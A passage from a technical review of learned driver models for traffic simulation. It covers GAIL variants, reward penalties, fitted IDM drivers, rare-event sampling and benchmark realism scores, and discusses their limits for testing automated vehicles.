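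In *DecompGAIL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified one reason why training many cars with a shared critic is unstable. The critic's inputs include the behavior of each car's neighbors. If two neighbors crash into each other, the scene looks unlike human traffic, and a car that is driving well nearby gets a low reward. They trained a modern version of PS-GAIL on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset with 5 neighbors, 10 neighbors or every neighbor within 60 m as input. The more neighbors they included, the more the scores fluctuated and the less realistic the simulation became. Training was stable when they scored each car separately against the map and against each neighbor. Their policy network and traffic differed from those of 2018, so the experiment does not show how much this problem affected the original PS-GAIL.

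### Penalties for bad driving

PS-GAIL learns only from the recordings and contains no rule against crashing. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, added such rules as penalties in the reward and called the method Reward Augmented Imitation Learning (RAIL). They tried a version with all-or-nothing penalties and one in which two of the penalties rise gradually:

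| Behavior | All-or-nothing penalty | Gradual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | *R* | *R* |
| Leaving the road | *R* from 0.1 m beyond the edge | Rises from 0 to *R*, starting 0.5 m inside the edge |
| Hard braking | *R*/2 from 3 m/s² | Rises from 0 at 2 m/s² to *R*/2 at 3 m/s² |

If several penalties apply at once, only the largest one counts. After trying values of *R* up to 5,000, the researchers chose 2,000 for the all-or-nothing version and 1,000 for the gradual one.

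Under the all-or-nothing version, a car that hits another while braking at 3.5 m/s² receives a penalty of 2,000, because the collision penalty of 2,000 is larger than the braking penalty of 1,000. A car that is 0.2 m inside the road edge and braking at 2.6 m/s² receives no penalty. Under the gradual version, the second car's position is halfway between 0.5 m inside the edge and 0.1 m beyond it, which gives a penalty of 500. Its braking is 60% of the way from 2 to 3 m/s², which gives 300. The car receives the larger penalty, 500.

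In their 2020 review, Bhattacharyya and colleagues described the gradual penalties as an early warning that helps the policy connect a bad outcome with the actions that caused it. If a half-degree steering error makes a car drift toward the edge at 17 cm per second, the penalty rises for about three and a half seconds before the all-or-nothing version would apply.

The penalty for hard braking is half that for a collision because the designers considered it less serious, but both penalties apply at every step. A one-second emergency stop at more than 3 m/s² would incur 10 penalties of 1,000, or 10,000 in total before discounting. A collision would incur only 2,000 if it ended the run, as it did in Kuefler and colleagues' training. The penalties alone could then make crashing score better than a long emergency stop, and the critic's score would have to offset the difference.

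For this experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues divided the 45 minutes of Los Angeles traffic into three consecutive parts. They trained on the first and tested on the other two, again controlling 100 cars for 20 seconds. The test used new drivers on the same road. For each setting, they trained three policies and tested the one that did best in the training environment.

Both versions of RAIL stayed closer to the recorded speeds, positions and lane offsets than PS-GAIL throughout the 20 seconds, and the gradual version stayed closest. RAIL also reduced collisions, road departures and hard braking. These reductions show that the penalties worked, but they are weak evidence of human-like driving because the researchers had trained the policy to avoid these events.

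The number of lane changes, the time gap to the car ahead and the distribution of speeds are more informative because no penalty targeted them directly. All three moved closer to the human recordings than under PS-GAIL. The penalties can still affect them indirectly, since a car that loses reward for collisions and hard braking has a reason to leave a longer gap, and traffic with fewer crashes flows at more normal speeds. But the penalties contained no information about how often people change lanes or how much space they leave, so a closer match on these measures is still evidence in RAIL's favor.

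RAIL did less well on recordings of German highways, where Chen, Ji and colleagues used it as a baseline in *Combining Model-Based Controllers and Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Traffic Simulation*. Across 40 scenes, RAIL's cars were off the road in 17.4% of frames and had 4.9 collisions per 100 cars. The IDM, combined with a steering controller, never left the road. It had 1.3 collisions per 100 cars with its default settings and 7.1 with settings fitted to the data. Real speeds clustered around 24, 34 and 39 m/s, whereas RAIL's were spread fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 35.5 m/s. One of the researchers, Katherine Driggs-Campbell, had worked on RAIL, but the team was promoting its own model and so had less reason to tune RAIL carefully. Even so, the results show that penalties for leaving the road do not guarantee that cars will stay on it.

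### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The 2019 paper also contains a proof that penalties do not stop the imitation process from converging. The theorem concerns ρ, the distribution of situations and actions that a policy produces. It treats the penalized behavior as forbidden and considers only the set Σ of distributions in which all cars drive alike and forbidden behavior has zero probability. Training then converges to the member of this set that is closest to human driving:

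$$\min_{\rho\in\Sigma}\int\!\!\int\left(\rho_{\text{human}}(s,a)-\rho(s,a)\right)^2\,ds\,da$$

The main step is that Σ is convex, meaning that any mixture of two of its members also belongs to it. If two distributions give forbidden behavior zero probability, so does any mixture of them. The constraint therefore creates no new obstacles to convergence.

The proof requires a policy and a critic that can represent any function, a critic that reaches its optimum in every iteration, and policy updates that always improve the objective. Actual training meets none of these conditions exactly. The group's policies draw each action from a single Gaussian, so they cannot make both swerving left and swerving right likely without also making going straight likely. The critic gets only a limited number of updates before the policy changes again, and TRPO estimates each improvement from noisy samples.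 Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the assumptions may not hold exactly in practice.

The theorem and the program differ in two more ways. The proof treats the best critic as proportional to the difference between the human and learned distributions. This is correct if the critic's overall size is limited, but a Wasserstein critic is limited in steepness instead, so its optimum is generally different. The program also uses a finite penalty, which discourages forbidden behavior but doesn't rule it out. The theorem is best read as a result about an idealized version of RAIL, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular trained network has converged to anything close to human driving.

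### Averaged drivers and missing behavior

Even in the ideal case, the theorem guarantees only the closest distribution within Σ. If human driving lies outside Σ, perfect training will not reproduce it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues identified two ways this limitation changes the simulated drivers.

Parameter sharing averages the drivers together. Suppose nine in ten drivers follow at a time gap of 2 seconds and the tenth follows at 0.5 seconds. A policy that cannot tell them apart may settle near the mean of 1.85 seconds. If the car ahead brakes to a stop and each follower brakes equally hard after a one-second reaction time, a follower avoids a crash only if its time gap is at least one second. The driver at 0.5 seconds crashes, but a simulated car at 1.85 seconds does not, so the simulated traffic has the right average gap but none of these crashes.

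A shared policy could in principle reproduce the mixture of gaps, but each car would still need a way to keep its own style. Bhattacharyya and colleagues listed the lack of distinct driving styles as a limitation of RAIL and proposed hidden style variables, which Burn-InfoGAIL had already used for a single car. The problem extends beyond this group's models. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) describe the collapse of many simulated drivers into similar behavior as a central failure of this kind of training.

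Penalties instead cut off part of the range of human behavior, an effect Bhattacharyya and colleagues call truncation. They expected this to matter little because recorded drivers normally obey the constraints, for example by staying on the road. This is less true of braking. The recorded drivers in Kuefler and colleagues' experiment braked harder than 3 m/s² more often than the GAIL policy with memory did, so a penalty on hard braking removes real human behavior. Guo and colleagues similarly object that handwritten rewards in general introduce the designer's bias and may miss the complexity of human driving.

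Truncation probably improves studies of ordinary traffic flow, since most of the collisions it removes are errors of the model. It is a problem in safety tests, where an automated vehicle has to cope with drivers who stop suddenly or drift out of a lane. Traffic trained to avoid this behavior will produce it too rarely, so the automated vehicle will look safer than it is. Removing the penalties would not solve this, because PS-GAIL's extra crashes come from its own mistakes and may not resemble human drivers' crashes.

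An automated vehicle may also drive differently from the traffic in which PS-GAIL and RAIL train their simulated drivers, which consists of recorded people and copies of the shared policy. The critic can check only whether interactions resemble the recorded ones. As Rahmani and colleagues point out, such resemblance does not establish that simulated drivers respond correctly when another vehicle does something new. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left testing their simulated drivers alongside an automated vehicle to future work.

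## Whether the learned drivers are good enough for safety tests

A safety test in simulation estimates how often an automated vehicle would crash on real roads, and errors in the simulated drivers can make this estimate too high or too low. In a hypothetical example, real drivers cut in closely in front of the vehicle once every 1,000 miles, and it crashes in one of every 10,000 cut-ins, or once per 10 million miles. If simulated drivers cut in only once every 2,000 miles, the estimate falls to one crash per 20 million miles, half the real rate.

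If the simulated drivers also hit the vehicle once every 5 million miles through mistakes that people would not make, the estimate rises to one crash per 4 million miles, which makes the vehicle look two and a half times as dangerous as it is. If they caused only one such crash every 20 million miles, the two errors would cancel and the total would be right, but half the crashes would come from mistakes that people would not make. If an engineer then made the vehicle handle every cut-in safely, the simulated crash rate would fall only by half.

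A driver model for safety tests has to take risks as often as people do and rarely crash through its own errors. The group's GAIL drivers had trouble with both, since they rarely braked hard and often collided.

### Fitting a formula to each driver

In their 2020 work on parameter estimation, Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared GAIL with a much simpler alternative, the IDM with separate settings for each driver. They estimated the settings with a particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses about each driver and improves it frame by frame. Each guess, or particle, consists of the driver's desired speed and the amount by which their acceleration varies at random around the value the IDM gives. They left the other settings at their defaults.

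For every recorded frame, the filter uses the particles to predict the vehicle's next position and compares the predictions with the recording. It then draws a new set of particles from the old one, favoring those whose predictions were more accurate, and adds a little noise to the best fifth to keep the set from settling on one value too early.

For example, a driver with the default settings accelerates at about 0.8 m/s² when travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a car at the same speed. If the recorded driver holds a steady speed instead, the formula fits best with a desired speed of about 24 m/s, and the filter keeps particles near that value. The filter needs many frames to reach an estimate, because this acceleration moves the car only 4 mm further in a tenth of a second, which makes a single frame weak evidence.

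The researchers tested the models on 15 scenarios from NGSIM and 15 from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. In each scenario, the model drove 20 vehicles for five seconds:

| Model | NGSIM position error (m) | NGSIM collision count | HighD position error (m) | HighD collision count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM fitted to each driver | 5.90 | 0 | 8.02 | 0 |
| GAIL | 10.42 | 53 | 13.63 | 15 |
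| Constant speed | 6.24 | 113 | 2.42 | 0 |
| Constant acceleration of 1 m/s² | 12.64 | 119 | 11.01 | 27 |

The fitted IDM beat GAIL on every measure, but part of its advantage may come from the design of the test. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe fitting each driver model to a recorded trajectory and then simulating five seconds of driving, but they don't mention using a separate stretch of driving for the test. If they used the same stretch for both, they tested the IDM on the data used to fit it. The IDM vehicles also only had to follow the car ahead, whereas a GAIL policy has to steer as well. On NGSIM, the fitted IDM's error was only 0.34 m lower than that of a constant-speed model, while both models' errors varied by about 2 m between scenarios.

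The collision counts probably go up at every time step in which one vehicle overlaps another. The researchers do not define the count, but 20 vehicles could hardly have 113 separate crashes in five seconds. If so, two cars that overlap for two seconds would add at least 20 to an NGSIM count, at 10 frames per second, and at least 50 to a HighD count, at 25 frames per second. The counts could then rank models on one dataset but could not give a crash rate.

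The HighD results show that position error can be misleading. Traffic in that dataset flowed freely, so most drivers held their speed, and the constant-speed model had by far the smallest error. But that model would be useless for testing an automated vehicle, because its drivers, like the cars in log replay, never respond to anything. Position error over a few seconds mostly measures how well a model handles uneventful driving, which makes up most of any recording.

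Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, point out that a small error can still mean a crash, since a simulated car that drifts sideways into its neighbor may be only slightly out of position. They propose checking first whether the model chooses the same maneuver as the human driver, and only then how it carries out the maneuver. They tested a model that other researchers had built to help an automated vehicle predict its neighbors, which infers drivers' goals from recorded behavior. The model chose the same maneuver as the human driver in only 40% of predictions.

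The fitted IDM had no collisions, but its formula guarantees that, so the result does not prove that the model is realistic either. It also produced no hard braking in a congested NGSIM scenario. Its simulated drivers therefore take too few risks, which is the first error in the invented example.

### Merging and a driving Turing test

In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering*, Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues (2021) extended the method to merging, where drivers have to negotiate for space. They used a version of the IDM with a cooperation setting from 0 to 1. A driver at 1 slows down to let a merging car in, and a driver at 0 ignores it until it has entered the lane. For values in between, the driver's response depends on when each car is likely to reach the merge point.

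The researchers fitted this model to 87 vehicles in 15 merging scenes, which lasted 50 seconds on average. They then pooled the particles from all the drivers. A simulator can draw from this pool to create new drivers, whereas the earlier fits only reproduced particular drivers. The resulting traffic had no collisions, and its positions and speeds were closer to the recordings than those of three other versions of the IDM. Fully cooperative drivers did not collide either, but they were so cautious that their speeds fell toward zero. The researchers used the same recordings for fitting and for these comparisons.

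They also ran a "driving Turing test". They showed 21 people ten videos, some replaying recorded merges and some showing simulated ones, and asked which were real. The participants were right in 117 of 210 answers (55.71%). The published breakdown adds up to 213 answers, but this changes the accuracy by less than a percentage point. Guessing would produce a score at least this high about 6% of the time. If the answers were independent, the true accuracy could be from 49% to 62%.

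People had trouble telling the simulated merges from real ones. This is better evidence of realism than position error, because viewers can accept a merge that differs from the recorded one. But they judged how individual clips looked, and a safety estimate also depends on how often events happen. Viewers couldn't tell from ten videos if dangerous cut-ins happened half as often in the simulation as on the road.

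Bhattacharyya and colleagues also generated traffic from hand-chosen settings, which exposed another source of false danger. Their free-flow drivers had an average desired time gap of 5 seconds, so at 29 m/s their desired gap was about 150 m. The cars started closer together than that, so followers braked sharply in the first few seconds to widen the gap. The researchers acknowledged that this braking was not typical of real driving and advised letting the traffic settle before a test or starting the cars further apart.

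In *A Gray Box Model for Characterizing Driver Behavior* (2022), Jung, Senanayake and Kochenderfer added lane changes by combining the IDM with MOBIL. They estimated desired speed, randomness, politeness, and a lane-changing parameter.

None of these experiments measured the safety of an automated vehicle, and the group still described such tests as a hope in the 2023 revision of its review of GAIL.

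### Searching for rare crashes

Another team had already used GAIL drivers this way in 2018. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues placed an automated vehicle among five simulated cars on a 2 km model of Interstate 80. They trained several GAIL policies on NGSIM and used the differences between them to define a probability distribution over the weights in the network's last layer. For each run, they drew one set of weights for all five cars, along with the cars' starting positions and speeds, so driving style could vary from run to run but not between the cars in a run.

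The researchers measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run, and estimated the probability *p* that it would fall below a threshold. Plain simulation counts the dangerous runs, which is slow when *p* is small. A relative error of ε requires roughly

$$N \approx \frac{1}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. If *p* is one in 100,000 and the acceptable error is 10%, this is 10 million runs.

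Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating more dangerous traffic and then correcting for it. Each run's weight is its probability in normal traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic, so a run that is ten times as likely in the altered traffic counts as a tenth of a run. O'Kelly and colleagues found suitable traffic with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly simulates a batch of runs, selects the most dangerous ones (1% in their main experiment), and shifts the distribution toward them. They limited how far the network weights could move to keep the drivers reasonably human-like. The altered traffic boxed the automated vehicle in, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster.

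The altered traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation. For one tested vehicle and the strictest threshold, 100,000 runs gave these estimates of dangerous runs per million:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Importance sampling | 19.8 | 8.9 |
| Plain simulation with 1.3 million runs, for reference | 12.4 | 3.1 |

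Plain simulation would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match the smaller standard error. That figure excludes the additional 500,000 runs used to search for the altered traffic for this vehicle. The events were also fairly common by road-safety standards. They occurred 12.4 times per million runs of 2 km, or about once every 100,000 miles, whereas human drivers in the United States travel about 90 million miles per death.

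The weights correct for the deliberate change in the traffic, but not for errors in the original GAIL drivers. If those drivers cut in half as often as people do, importance sampling gives the same halved estimate as plain simulation, but faster. O'Kelly and colleagues recognized that the probability is meaningful only if the model of normal traffic is accurate. They argued that even with an inaccurate model, the search can still find dangerous situations, which helps engineers find weaknesses. They checked their estimates against plain simulation with the same drivers, not against crashes on the road.

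### Traffic models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now compare traffic models on a shared benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Alex Kuefler, who led the 2017 GAIL experiment, co-wrote the paper that introduced the benchmark. A model receives about one second of recorded traffic and continues the scene for eight seconds. According to *ECoSim* (2026), the model controls up to 128 road users and produces 32 different futures for each scene.

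The scoring avoids one flaw of position error. For each of nine features, the 32 futures define a probability distribution, and the model scores well if the recorded future is probable under it. According to Rahmani and colleagues, the features cover how road users move, how close they come to one another, and whether they stay on the road. If a driver might change lanes after either three seconds or five, a model can include both possibilities among its futures without losing much. A weighted average of the nine results gives a realism score between 0 and 1:

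| Traffic | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Every road user keeps a constant velocity | 0.399 |
| SUMO, a rule-based simulator (2024 benchmark) | 0.653 |
| SMART | 0.781 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.786 |
| AutoWorld | 0.787 |
| The recorded traffic itself | 0.833 |

The scores for constant velocity and recorded traffic come from *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026). The SUMO score comes from *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), and the other three come from *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026). Constant velocity had the smallest position error on the German highways, but here it comes last by a wide margin. The best models close almost 90% of the gap between its score and that of recorded traffic. SUMO is well behind them, but it has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters.

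SMART divides motion into short standard movements and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. It learns by behavioral cloning, the method whose errors grew after about two seconds in the 2017 experiment. One likely reason for its success is that it has more data. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains more than 480,000 nine-second scenes, or about 1,200 hours of traffic, compared with an hour and a half in NGSIM. The training process also adds noise to the recordings so that SMART learns to recover from small errors.

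GAIL now serves as a second stage of training. Guo and colleagues first trained a network based on SMART to clone human driving, then improved it with DecompGAIL, their more stable form of PS-GAIL. The improved network scored only 0.005 higher than SMART. Training in simulation still helps, but on this benchmark it helps far less than it did with the Stanford group's small networks and dataset.

A driver model can score high on realism and still crash far too often. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested SMART, which scored 0.763 for realism and had a collision rate of 5.5%. A version with further training scored 0.765 and had a collision rate of 4.7%. At the rate Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers, someone who drives 80 m in eight seconds has about a one in ten million chance of a reported crash.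 Imprecisely recorded vehicle outlines can make cars seem to touch, but they would have to account for nearly all of SMART's collisions to bring its rate down to the human one.

Such crashes barely affect the score because almost no recorded scene contains one. A model whose cars collide in 5% of its futures still assigns about 95% probability to the recorded outcome of no collision. For the same reason, halving the frequency of a maneuver that occurs in one scene in a hundred would hardly change the average score.

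Wang and colleagues trace some of the bad driving to the way companies collect data. Waymo records traffic with sensors on a moving car. If a driver ahead brakes for an obstacle those sensors can't detect, the recording includes the braking but not its cause, and a model can learn to stop for no reason. Drone recordings such as HighD should have this problem less often. Wang and colleagues trained a second network to recognize unreasonable behavior and steer the simulator away from it, which reduced collisions by 31.2%.

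In the test closest to the Stanford group's original purpose, separate software controls one vehicle and the traffic model drives the rest. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues ran such a test on nuPlan, another large driving dataset. With AutoWorld driving the traffic, the separately controlled vehicle collided with other road users at a rate of 10.5% when a rule-based planner controlled it and 13.1% when a learned planner did. With Nexus, an older traffic model, the rates were 34.5% and 38.3%.

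These figures do not reliably measure how safe either planner is. The simulated road users also collided with one another, at rates of 8.9% and 11.3%, so many of the planners' own collisions may have been caused by the simulated drivers, like the false crashes in the invented example. Changing the traffic model also changed each planner's collision rate about threefold, far more than the difference between the two planners.
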